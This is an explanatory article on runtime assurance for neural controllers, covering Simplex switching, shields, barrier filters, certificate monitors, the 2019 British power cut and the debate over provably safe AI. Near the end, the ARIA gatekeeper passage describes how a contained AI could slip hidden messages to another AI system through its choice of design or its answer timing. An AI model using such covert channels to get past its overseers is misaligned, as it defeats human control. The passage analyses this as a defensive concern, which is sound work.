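Engineers have used this arrangement, called Simplex, since the 1990s. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes its three parts: an unverified advanced controller, a simpler verified controller, and a verified decision module that switches between them. The module has to switch while the simpler controller can still recover. Checking only whether the next state is safe could leave the switch too late, because physical systems have inertia.

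Suppose the backup is the toy battery controller, which removes a fifth of the deviation each second. The main controller is a neural network that, at its worst, adds 0.03 Hz to the deviation each second. It fails this way when the frequency is exactly 50 Hz. If we ignore disturbances before the handover, the risk depends on when the backup takes over.

| Handover after | Deviation at handover | Risk of leaving ±0.2 Hz in the next minute |
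|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 0.09 Hz | 3 in 10 million |
| 4 seconds | 0.12 Hz | 2 in a million |
| 5 seconds | 0.15 Hz | 7 in 100,000 |
| 6 seconds | 0.18 Hz | 3 in 1,000 |

To keep the risk at or below one in a million, the backup has to take over at 0.11 Hz or less, which means within three seconds.

The monitor has to switch to the backup even sooner, because the main controller's next action is unknown. From 0.11 Hz, the backup would reduce the deviation to 0.8 × 0.11 = 0.088 Hz before the next disturbance. The main controller may therefore run for another second only if its worst action would leave a deviation of at most 0.088 Hz before that disturbance. That action could raise a deviation of x to x + 0.03 Hz, so x can be at most 0.058 Hz. In this example, the monitor must switch after two seconds, when the deviation reaches 0.06 Hz.

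Such a low threshold would often interrupt a good controller, because the deviation is above 0.058 Hz about 8% of the time in normal running. A threshold of 0.12 Hz would cut this to about 0.03%, but a faulty controller could then raise the risk to about 7 in 1,000 before the backup took over.

### Checking each command

The monitor can avoid most of these interruptions by looking at the command the main controller actually proposes. Black-Box Simplex does this, and it also removes the need for a verified backup, which is hard to build for a system with nonlinear equations. Each step works as follows:

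1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. The backup proposes a plan that starts with this command and should keep the system safe for ever if the plan's last command is repeated.
3. The decision module checks the whole plan against the world model.
4. If the plan passes in time, the module carries out the first command and stores the rest. Otherwise it continues with the plan it stored earlier.

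Mehmood and colleagues prove safety by induction. The system starts with a safe plan, and the module replaces it only with another safe plan, so there is always one to follow. The proof holds even if both controllers are wrong or stop responding. A module that rejected every new plan would also be safe but useless, so a second theorem gives conditions under which the main controller keeps full control: its commands must always be recoverable, the backup must find a safe plan whenever one exists, and the module must accept every safe plan.

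For the battery, the module could accept any command that leaves at most 0.088 Hz before the next disturbance. A network that behaved like the toy controller would break this rule about 0.1% of the time, and the backup would then issue the same command the network had proposed.

Random disturbances complicate the induction. Dalrymple's version requires only that the backup be "very likely" to recover after each action. If each accepted command can add a risk of one in a million, 60 commands can add 60 in a million. The certificate for the whole system has to include this accumulated risk, just as the supermartingale bound adds c at every step. To keep the total below one in a million per minute, the battery's module would need a stricter rule than 0.088 Hz.

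Mehmood and colleagues tested their design, Black-Box Simplex, on simulated F-16 aircraft that start on a circle and fly towards its centre. The backup used neural networks that imitate a collision-avoidance system. Most analysis of that system had covered only two aircraft. With three aircraft controlled by the networks alone, two came within 175 feet of each other, and anything under 500 feet counts as a near mid-air collision. Black-Box Simplex was required to keep the aircraft at least 1,500 feet apart, and the closest they came was 1,602 feet. With four aircraft, both methods were safe, but the aircraft made much larger detours under the networks alone.

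The largest test had 15 aircraft and 240 variables, far more than any of the systems with neural certificates described earlier. The module could handle this many because it checks one plan at a time instead of every possible state. The aircraft stayed at least 1,500.5 feet apart and fell into a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed.

However, these checks simulated aircraft without random disturbances such as gusts of wind. They may also be too slow for real use. The software simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time, so a single processor would simulate 15 aircraft less than four times faster than real time. The module chooses a command every two seconds, and in that time the processor could simulate only about seven seconds of flight, while crossing the circle takes nearly two minutes. Running the simulations in parallel could solve this. Accounting for uncertainty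 can also be fast if the equations are simple. For seven robots with linear equations, a laptop took about two milliseconds to calculate every position they might reach.

### Systems that can't be switched off

Some systems can end a safe plan by stopping, as when a car pulls over or a drone lands. F-16s have to keep moving in flight, so Mehmood and colleagues' first stored plan has each one fly in its own circle forever. A real aircraft could do this only until it ran low on fuel, so the plan gives people time to intervene but is not permanently safe.

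A power grid can't stop. Disconnecting the battery would be a poor backup, because the frequency in the toy model often leaves its band when the battery is idle. The backup has to keep controlling the frequency, which takes energy. If it might have to supply 20 MW for ten minutes before another source takes over, the battery must keep 3.3 megawatt-hours in reserve. The monitor then has to switch to the backup before the charge falls below that level, even if the frequency is exactly on target.

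Many batteries with the same monitor might also switch to their backups at the same moment. A backup that is safe alone may be unsafe when a thousand copies of it start at once, much as the two batteries together overcorrected. The certificate would also have to cover simultaneous switching.

### Shields and barrier filters

Switching takes all control away from the main controller. A shield interferes less because it only removes unsafe actions before the controller chooses. Suppose the deviation is 0.10 Hz and the battery can remove 0%, 10%, 20% or 50% of it, leaving 0.10, 0.09, 0.08 or 0.05 Hz. Under the 0.088 Hz rule, the shield removes the first two actions and the controller chooses between the other two.

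Engineers can calculate such lists in advance from a finite model like the interval abstraction described earlier. Dalrymple also considered using shields during training. The verifier would then have to be sound, fast enough to run in real time, and differentiable, meaning the training program could calculate how a small change in the network would affect the result. He doubted that anyone could achieve all three for a realistic world model.

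Researchers use the word "shield" inconsistently. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger, 2024) applies it to methods that switch to a backup when the system gets close to danger.

A control barrier filter lets the controller choose first, then changes the action as little as safety allows. It uses a function B that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge, the opposite sign from the barrier functions above. In a simple version, the filter requires

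dB/dt ≥ −B

with time in seconds. B may fall, but it must fall more slowly as the system approaches the edge.

For a battery without disturbances, let B = 0.04 − x², and let u be the rate at which the controller changes the deviation. The condition becomes 2xu ≤ 0.04 − x². At a deviation of 0.10 Hz, the controller may increase it by up to 0.15 Hz per second. At 0.19 Hz the limit is about 0.01 Hz per second, and at 0.2 Hz it is zero. If the network outputs a rate of 0.05 Hz per second, the filter leaves it unchanged at 0.10 Hz but reduces it to about 0.01 at 0.19 Hz.

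The filter fails if no available action meets the condition, for example when a power loss moves the frequency faster than the battery can counteract. Mehmood and colleagues point out that the calculation may also find a poor solution, whereas their design can always return to a stored plan. Riccardi and colleagues compute sets of permitted actions, so the controller can fall back on any action in the set if the optimiser finds no solution.

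### Looking ahead

These methods use a proof or a model to evaluate actions. A monitor can also test the certificate itself, because the certificate's conditions concern what happens from one moment to the next.

*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) describes a method that checks only the part of the state space that the system could soon reach. A single path through six variables needs only about 100 grid points, instead of the trillion needed to cover every state. Nobody knows the exact path in advance, but limits on the controller's commands confine it to a region that stays fairly small for a short time.

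At each step, their monitor calculates this region. If the region includes an unsafe state, the monitor finds the nearby boundary where the barrier function is zero and checks the certificate's conditions there. Each of the network's neurons is either on or off, so the boundary splits into pieces on which the check needs only linear inequalities. If a condition fails, the monitor raises an alarm and can start the backup. For the backup to start in time, the monitor must finish each check before the next reading and look two readings further ahead than the backup needs.

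The monitor was tested on a simulated satellite approaching another, with six variables and a control step of 0.1 seconds. A conventional verifier confirmed two small certificates in 50 and 253 seconds. It found a fault in a large one within about six seconds, but ran for over two hours on a medium-sized one without reaching a result. The monitor found faults in the large and medium-sized certificates, and its checks took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average.

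For the large certificate, the monitor raised an alarm in 5 of 323 runs when it looked 4 seconds ahead, and in 181 when it looked 20 seconds ahead. It raised none for the two confirmed certificates. But an alarm means only that the certificate fails somewhere the satellite might go. Henzinger and colleagues don't report how many flagged runs would have stayed safe without intervention, so the rate of unnecessary interventions is unknown. They also warn that the backup may react too late if the system is already near the edge of its certified region.

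The monitor uses the world model to predict where the satellite can go, so it can detect a bad certificate but may miss an error in the model.

### Repairing a controller

Yu and colleagues use monitoring to improve a controller and its certificate when the system's equations are unknown. Their basic monitor compares consecutive readings, taken 0.1 seconds apart, and flags states that are unsafe or break a certificate condition. A predictive version estimates how soon the system could reach such a state, given a limit on acceleration. The learning program then retrains the controller and certificate networks on the flagged states.

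In one simulation, a delivery drone had to avoid 1,024 others. At first it was safe 93.99% of the time. Retraining only on states where it was already unsafe raised this to 96.61%, while retraining on certificate violations as well raised it to 99.13%. The second method also needed fewer flagged states, 548 compared with 878. This is probably because a certificate can fail before the drone becomes unsafe, so the network also trains on the states that lead to danger.

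The repaired drone was still unsafe for about one second in every two minutes, and one of the certificate's conditions still failed about 9% of the time. Yu and colleagues give no guarantee for the result. They also don't report a false-alarm rate in their main results, though a false alarm during training does little more than add some extra data. The method is useful for debugging in a simulator, where a drone can crash safely, but engineers would still have to verify the new controller before using it.

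### Betting against the certificate

Random systems are harder to monitor because a supermartingale may rise on any particular step; only its expected value has to stay within the limit. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) solves this by having the monitor bet imaginary money that the certificate is wrong.

In their example, a robot moves towards a target but sometimes slips backwards. The certificate allows slips on at most a quarter of steps. Suppose the monitor starts with £1, multiplies its money by 1.3 after a slip and by 0.9 after a forward step. If exactly a quarter of steps are slips, the average multiplier is

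0.25 × 1.3 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 1

so the bet is fair. With fewer slips, the monitor loses money on average. By the same reasoning as for the village millionaires, its chance of ever reaching £20 is at most 5%, however long it runs. The monitor raises an alarm at £20, which limits the probability of a false alarm to 5%.

The money typically reaches £20 after about 38 steps if half the steps are slips, and after about 600 if 30% are. The actual monitor adjusts its bets using past readings, and its best version gives more weight to readings from similar states. The table shows how that version performed in 50 runs of each test.

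| System and fault | Runs with an alarm | Median delay in readings |
|---|---|---|
| Building, 8% heating loss | 50 | 3,043 |
| Building, 12% heating loss | 50 | 732 |
| Tanks, burst probability 0.35 | 0 | – |
| Tanks, burst probability 0.45 | 34 | 28,507 |
| Linear controller, 5% loss of feedback | 16 | – |
| Linear controller, 20% loss of feedback | 50 | 2,264 |

At one reading per second, the delays range from 12 minutes to almost eight hours. With a 5% loss of feedback, the certificate's condition failed at every step, but most runs ended without an alarm because the effect was small compared with the random variation. Versions that ignored similarity between states never detected the faults in the building.

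The 5% limit applies to each monitored system over its whole life, so a million home batteries could produce 50,000 false alarms. Lowering the limit to one in a million means waiting until the money reaches £1m, which takes about 4.6 times as long.

These delays are too long for the monitor to trigger the switch to the backup in an emergency. The alarm is more useful as a warning that the certificate no longer applies. It also casts doubt on the backup if the backup's proof uses the same world model. This is a good reason for the requirement in Dalrymple's 2025 call that the backup meet the specification in a wider variety of situations than the main controller. For the battery, engineers could certify the main controller for disturbances of up to 0.02 Hz and the backup for up to 0.03 Hz.

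### What a monitor can miss

A monitor can check only what it measures. If the battery has no temperature sensor, its cells can overheat while every frequency check passes.

A faulty sensor can make the system look safer than it is. If the frequency meter sticks at exactly 50 Hz, the certificate function never rises and the betting monitor only loses money. Comparing readings with the world model, as ARIA plans to do, would soon reveal the fault, because the model predicts random changes of about 0.02 Hz every second.

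A meter that always reads 0.05 Hz too low is worse. The battery then holds the real frequency about 0.05 Hz too high, while the readings vary around 50 Hz and follow x′ = 0.8x + w exactly. No test of those readings can reveal the error, but the risk of leaving the band within a minute rises from 1 in 10 million to about 2 in 10,000. Engineers need a second, independent meter to detect the error.

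Some changes are also too fast for monitoring to catch. The sudden loss of a large power station could push the frequency out of the band within a few seconds, and earlier readings might contain no sign of it. Engineers have to include such events in the world model and design the backup to survive them. Monitoring would usually be fast enough if the standard deviation of the disturbances rose from 0.02 to 0.03 Hz. A bet designed for exactly that change would take about 14 seconds on average to reach £20, and the battery would still have only about a 0.3% chance of leaving the band in a full minute.

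## What a proved bound says about the real system

A certificate is an "if … then" claim, although people usually quote only the part after "then". The certificate built from exp(300x²) limits the toy battery's risk of leaving the ±0.2 Hz band within a minute to 0.006%. That figure applies to a real grid only if several conditions hold:

- The deviation is within ±0.02 Hz when the minute starts.
- Each second brings a Gaussian disturbance with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of no more than 0.02 Hz, whatever the frequency has done before.
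- The battery removes a fifth of the deviation every second, so it never runs out of charge, reaches its power limit or reacts late.
- The meter shows the true frequency.
- The installed software computes the function that the engineers verified.
- The checker accepts only valid proofs.

Engineers can verify many of the conditions about the software and the checker by further proof. The other conditions concern a grid, a battery and a meter, so they need measurements, inspections and judgement. Even if every condition holds, the bound covers only the harm named in the specification.

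### If the disturbances are twice as large

Suppose the standard deviation of the disturbances is really 0.04 Hz. The variance v of the frequency deviation soon settles at the level where each second's correction balances the new disturbance:

v = 0.64v + 0.04²

This gives a standard deviation of 0.04/0.6, or about 0.067 Hz, so the edge of the band is three standard deviations from zero. The chance of being outside the band at any given second late in the minute is 0.27%, about 44 times the bound certified for the whole minute. The chance of leaving the band at some point during the minute is about 10%.

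The proof is correct for disturbances of 0.02 Hz, with which the expected value of exp(300x²) rises by at most 0.147 a second. With disturbances of 0.04 Hz, it rises by 4 when the deviation is zero and by far more near the edge of the band, so the theorem no longer applies. An engineer who had entered 0.04 could have proved a limit no better than about 37% with a function of this shape, and would probably not have approved the battery.

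Very small risks are especially sensitive to this kind of mistake. In the original model, the edge of the band is six standard deviations from zero. Halving that distance raises the true risk per minute about a millionfold, from one in ten million to one in ten.

A few minutes of readings would reveal a constant error of this size, but a temporary one is easy to miss. If the disturbances doubled in size for five stormy hours a year, their standard deviation over the year would rise only from 0.02 to about 0.02002 Hz. During those five hours, the battery would leave its band about 30 times.

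### Putting a number on doubt

Engineers can include doubt about the model in the total risk. The earlier formula, (1 − ε)ⁿ, where ε is the maximum chance of a model error at each of n steps, applies to a controller that is certain to be safe in the model. If the certificate allows a failure probability p, engineers must also subtract p, which gives (1 − ε)ⁿ − p.

Dalrymple and colleagues give the formula in a footnote without saying how errors at different steps relate to each other. The formula needs the limit ε to hold at each step even after the model has been right at every earlier step. Otherwise it can be too optimistic. With ε at 1% and 60 steps, it gives a confidence of 55%, but the confidence could be as low as 40% if no 60-step run ever contained more than one error. The expression 1 − nε is never too optimistic, and for a very small ε the two are almost equal.

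The formula also suits some errors better than others. A sudden power station failure can happen afresh each second, but a wrong value for the disturbances is usually wrong for the whole minute. Suppose engineers are willing to say that there is a 1% chance that the standard deviation is 0.04 Hz throughout. The total risk for the minute is then at most

0.99 × 0.006% + 0.01 × 10% ≈ 0.106%.

Nearly all of this total comes from the engineers' 1% doubt about the model. A certificate whose bound equalled the true risk in the model would lower the total only to 0.100%, while halving the doubt would lower it to 0.056%. Once a bound is well below the doubt about the model, further work on the proof does little to reduce the total.

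ε could come from the operating record. Suppose engineers compared the model with a year of readings, about 31.5 million seconds, and never saw a change that the model ruled out. By the rule of three, ε would then be at most about one in ten million per second, or six in a million per minute. Lowering that limit to one in a million per minute would take nearly six years of readings, as long as testing the battery directly.

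The proof still has an advantage over testing. Engineers who retrain the network have to start testing again, because six years of tests provide evidence about only one controller, while six years of checking the grid model can support proofs about many controllers, provided those controllers don't change how the rest of the grid behaves. Engineers can also use physics and the failure records of common components to check the model. But checking the model against individual readings finds only errors that show up in a single reading, such as a sudden jump of 0.2 Hz. It misses a doubling of the disturbances, which shows up only over many readings.

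### The power cut of 9 August 2019

At 16:52 on 9 August 2019, lightning struck a power line north of London. Protective equipment cleared the fault within a tenth of a second, as it routinely does. But several generators stopped supplying power at almost the same moment, and within about 90 seconds 1.15 million customers had lost electricity. Ofgem's *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020) traces the losses.

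| Time after the strike | What stopped supplying power | Total lost |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 second | Small local generators (150 MW), most of the Hornsea 1 wind farm (737 MW) and a steam turbine at Little Barford (244 MW) | Over 1,130 MW |
| Soon afterwards | Small generators that reacted to the rapid fall in frequency (350–430 MW) | About 1,500 MW |
| About a minute | A gas turbine at Little Barford (210 MW), then more small generators (about 200 MW) | At least 1,990 MW |

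National Grid ESO was holding reserves for a loss of 1,000 MW, slightly more than the 969 MW that was the largest single loss it had to prepare for. When the frequency fell below 48.8 Hz, automatic equipment disconnected customers to save the rest of the grid. National Grid ESO's *Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019) puts the generation lost by then at 1,691 MW, about 300 MW less than Ofgem's figure. The two accounts are largely consistent on the sequence of events.

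A correct certificate could have existed that afternoon. Suppose someone had proved that after any loss of up to 1,000 MW, the frequency would stay within its statutory limits or return to them within a minute. The power cut wouldn't contradict that proof, because the loss was larger. Ofgem similarly found that the security standard did not require the operator to prepare for both large generators failing almost together. It did not find that any breach by the operator had contributed to the power cut.

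A model with independent random failures would have made the event look practically impossible. In such a model, two power stations that each tripped once a year would trip within a second of each other about once in 16 million years, but a single lightning strike can trip both. The falling frequency caused further losses, because some small generators had safety settings that disconnected them when the frequency changed by more than 0.125 Hz per second. The toy model excludes this feedback, because its disturbance w never depends on the deviation x.

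The grid was also exposed to a more common event, a fault on one particular double-circuit line. Ofgem calculated that such a fault that day would have led to the loss of at least 1,600 MW, including the output of small generators that would have tripped.

Several assumptions about equipment failed too. Companies paid to supply extra power within ten seconds delivered 17% less than they should have, although Ofgem doubts that full delivery would have prevented the power cut. Simulations of Hornsea 1 had shown problems with its voltage control at its full planned output of 1,200 MW, but had not predicted that it would become unstable at 799 MW. The emergency disconnection cut off 892 MW of demand but relieved the national network of only about 350 MW, probably because another 550 MW of local generation was lost at the same time.

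Splitting the proof into components would not have solved this, because a proof for the grid would have assumed that each large generator stays connected after a lightning strike, as the rules require. For the Hornsea 1 wind farm, the grid operator had relied heavily on the owner's own statement that the farm complied.

A more cautious world model could include the possibility that any fault disconnects several generators at once. The operator would then have to buy more reserves or acknowledge that it had no guarantee for such cases. The choice involves money as well as safety, and National Grid ESO recommended reviewing whether the standard should require more resilience.

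### Verified software under attack

The best practical evidence for proofs comes from software, where the assumptions are easier to satisfy. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how DARPA's researchers rebuilt the software of a small drone and other vehicles. Before the rebuild, professional attackers spent six weeks on the original vehicles and found serious weaknesses in all of them. On the drone, they could crash the operator's computer during a flight and take over the controls.

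The researchers then wrote about 80,000 lines of new code for the drone. They proved that it would ignore any message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials, and would eventually act on every valid message it received. The attackers had the source code and another six weeks, but could not break in.

In the next, harder test, the researchers added ordinary, unverified camera software running on Linux and used seL4 to isolate it from the critical code. They gave the attackers full administrator control of the Linux part. The attackers destroyed the camera software while the drone was flying, but could not escape from the Linux part or disturb the flight.

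These results depend on the researchers' stated assumptions that the hardware worked correctly and that attackers could not touch the drone. Attackers could still jam the radio, because the theorem covers only messages that arrive. The theorems also do not rule out the drone flying into a tree.

The proof covers every possible message, so nobody has to estimate how often attackers will send each one. The battery's bound, however, depends on the probabilities of different disturbances.

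### Bugs at the edge of the proof

When verified software does fail, the cause is often something the proof did not cover. Fisher and colleagues cite a testing project that found 325 bugs in compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions. One of the compilers was CompCert, which has a proof of correctness. Its bugs were in an unverified part of the compiler and in the model of the hardware. The other compilers had bugs in the part corresponding to CompCert's verified core, but about six processor-years of testing found none of that kind in the core itself.

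Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, found the same pattern in three systems that keep copies of data on several computers. They found 16 bugs:

| Where the bug was | Number |
|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network, disk or operating system | 11 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
| Specification | 2 |
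| The proved protocols | 0 |

One system relied on each network read returning a whole request, and the server crashed when only part of a request arrived. Another relied on the network never losing or repeating messages, but sent them by a method that allows both, so a user could see an event's effect without seeing its cause. Two of the bugs in the tools could lead them to approve incorrect programs.

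Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the protocols, which is impressive because they searched for more than eight months and mature unverified systems have many. The connecting code was only a few hundred lines long in a typical system. They built tests aimed mainly at this kind of code, which could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. The study covers three research prototypes, so the proportions may differ elsewhere, but it suggests that engineers working on the battery should first test the code that reads the meter, converts units and sends power commands.

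### Can a proof reach the physical world?

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro took the strongest position in favour of proof in their 2023 paper, *Provably Safe Systems*. Its subtitle calls such systems the only path to controllable AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people). They want powerful AI to act on the world only through software and hardware with proved safety properties, down to the sensors and memory chips. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark says AGI without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as selling medicines without them is.

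Dickson replies in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world, where the dangers are. His example is the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars, for which engineers used formal verification to check the onboard software for internal faults but proved nothing about the landing itself. He cites an estimate that software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of that risk.

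The disagreement is partly about what "guarantee" means. Dickson understands supporters to be promising a failure rate of zero. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Ammann (2025) says that a guarantee can also be a proved upper limit, such as a 1% chance that a temperature exceeds 15°C. She agrees that the guarantee applies to a model of the system.

The more important dispute is about how accurate the model has to be. Dickson considers machines that make DNA to order. He argues that to prove a DNA sequence is harmless, scientists would have to simulate years of its effects on a whole human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Scientists also lack the starting data, since a map of about a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes.

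Ammann answers that a model can be useful without being exact, as long as it errs on the safe side. To show that a virus can't infect people, it would be enough to show that none of its proteins can get it into a human cell. This check would also reject some useful gene therapies. The answer is good for infection but weaker for harm in general, because the check would miss DNA inserted directly into human cells with gene-editing tools, which Dickson also mentions.

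In the comments on Ammann's post, Omohundro proposes to avoid the biology by having a biosafety board approve a list of sequences. The proof would show only that the machine can't make anything else. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects to guaranteed-safe AI in general because a world model moves the problem instead of solving it, since someone still has to show that the model matches reality. The objection also applies to Omohundro's list, but moving the problem can be worthwhile because a board can review a list of sequences far more easily than anyone can simulate a body.

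Omohundro also argues, in the comments on Dickson's post, that the known laws of physics already describe everything in ordinary life, and that engineers' models rest on them. Another commenter replies that engineers rarely derive their models from those laws, and instead fit approximations to experiments, then add wide safety margins against effects they can't model. The reply is convincing, but such models can still be useful, even when designers don't need particle physics to build them. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory helped reduce the rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

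Dickson also points out that even with a valid proof about a machine, a buyer can't easily tell whether the machine in front of them matches the one described in the proof, with the same wiring and no hidden changes. Ammann suggests cryptographic labels and tamper-resistant hardware. These would help, but Dickson is right that physical inspections would have to continue.

Dickson's prediction about AI has proved less accurate. He expected major AI support for this work to come only with superintelligence, if at all. AI systems have since written very large formal proofs, but he had accepted that AI would help with proofs. His main doubt was about models and specifications. Language models already draft both, though people still have to check the results.

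### Narrow controllers and general AI

The strength of the objections differs greatly between a battery and an AI agent that can browse the internet, write software and talk to people.

| Objection | Battery controller | General AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| The model is only approximate | Engineers can allow for a range of disturbances and still prove a useful bound | A model that allows everything people and computers might do would permit disasters after almost any action |
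| Nobody can measure the starting state completely | A frequency reading with a known error may be enough | The state includes what people believe and what software they run |
| Nobody can list every harm | Limits on power and temperature cover many of the serious ones | New abilities create new ways to cause harm |
| The proof may describe a different machine | The operator can inspect the battery | Users of an online service can't inspect it |

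Harm is hard to specify, as an example from the comments on Dickson's post shows. Engineers might prove that a program does exactly what its owner wants. To prove that it can't damage anything else, they would also have to rule out a series of ordinary requests that triggers an undiscovered bug in somebody else's database. They can't write that into a specification without knowing about the bug.

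Ammann accepts much of this. She considers the approach a poor fit for chatbots, chaotic systems and problems that depend on what particular individuals do. But she and Dickson are closer on narrow control tasks than their titles suggest. She recommends the approach for electricity grids, supply chains and other areas that scientists understand well, and he expects formal verification to improve drones and self-driving cars and to make the software in power plants more reliable.

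A critic replying to Ammann complained that supporters cite closed, well-understood systems to argue that the method is feasible, but powerful general AI to argue that it is important. This is a fair criticism of any argument that uses success with a battery as evidence about AGI. The same critic called the approach "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. A defender replied that the central papers were less than two years old and that ARIA was funding projects to test the idea. ARIA's physical pilots don't appear to have provided that demonstration yet.

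ARIA's gatekeeper plan connects the narrow case with the general one, because a contained AI would release only narrow products that come with proofs. The AI could still hide something harmful in a product that passes the check. For example, many different networks could satisfy the battery's certificate, and the AI could use its choice among them to send a hidden message to another AI system.

Ammann's remedy is to require a proof that the answer is the only one possible. The AI could then only give that answer or refuse, which conveys at most one bit of information. This works for a question with a single answer but not for designing a controller, where many designs are acceptable. For those, Ammann suggests limiting how much information the choice can carry. One commenter points out that the time the AI takes to answer could also carry a message. Another asks how much economically valuable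 work could meet such strict conditions, and Ammann gives no estimate.

### The certificate in a safety case

No single piece of evidence covers all the conditions listed at the start of this section, so engineers need to combine several in a safety case. Dalrymple and colleagues say developers should give a positive, quantified argument for safety, which may use theory, experiments or both.

For the battery, suppose the limit on leaving the ±0.2 Hz band is one in 10,000 for each minute that starts within ±0.02 Hz. That allows 100 failures per million such minutes, which engineers could divide as follows:

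| Claim | Main evidence | Allowance per million |
|---|---|---|
| The battery stays in the band if the model holds | Certificate | 60 |
| The grid behaves as the model allows | Operating data and studies of possible faults | 20 |
| The frequency reading is accurate | Calibration and two separate meters | 10 |
| The battery and its software work as described | Tests on the installed equipment | 10 |

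Adding the allowances is safe, as with the battery and its meter earlier, but multiplying probabilities is riskier. If each meter has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong in a given minute, and their faults are independent, both are wrong in one minute in a million. But if one fault in 100 has a cause that affects both meters, such as lightning, the figure rises to about 11 in a million, which already exceeds the allowance of ten.

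Most of these figures are less certain than the certificate's, and writing them down shows where more evidence would help most. Replacing exp(300x²) with the best function of the same shape would cut the first allowance from 60 to 4. Engineers could then add most of the difference to the allowance for the grid model, the part they know least about.

Tests on the installed equipment can catch faults that the proof leaves out. For example, engineers could feed the battery a false drop in frequency and find within seconds that its inverter responds late. Operating data are best used to check the conditions of the proof. An hour of readings can measure the spread of the disturbances, whereas confirming the 0.006% bound by counting failures would take about 50,000 minutes (five weeks) without a failure. When the data contradict a condition, engineers have to withdraw the claim even if the battery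 has never left its band.

### What regulators accept

Aviation regulators already accept proofs as part of the evidence for aircraft software. They recognise an industry standard, DO-178C, for planning, reviewing and testing this software. Since 2011, a supplement, DO-333, has allowed formal proofs to replace some tests if the method is sound and the developer justifies its assumptions. Developers must still test the software on the real hardware. Fisher and colleagues point out that this kind of certification greatly increases development costs, and suggest that developers could redirect some of the effort to verification.

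The standard suits conventional software, in which engineers can trace each piece of code back to a requirement. They can't do that with the weights of a neural network. A small filter or backup controller is easier to approve than the network it supervises, because engineers can write it as ordinary code.

No regulator appears to accept a certificate for a learned controller as sufficient evidence. In electricity, companies mainly have to show that their equipment meets technical rules. Britain's Grid Code requires a large generator to recover at least 90% of its output within half a second of a fault on the network. After the 2019 power cut, Ofgem called for more robust checks of whether generators, particularly complex ones, comply.

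A certificate could support an application to connect a battery, but the battery's owner should expect to answer questions about the certificate's assumptions first, as NESO had to before Ofgem approved its report on frequency risk.
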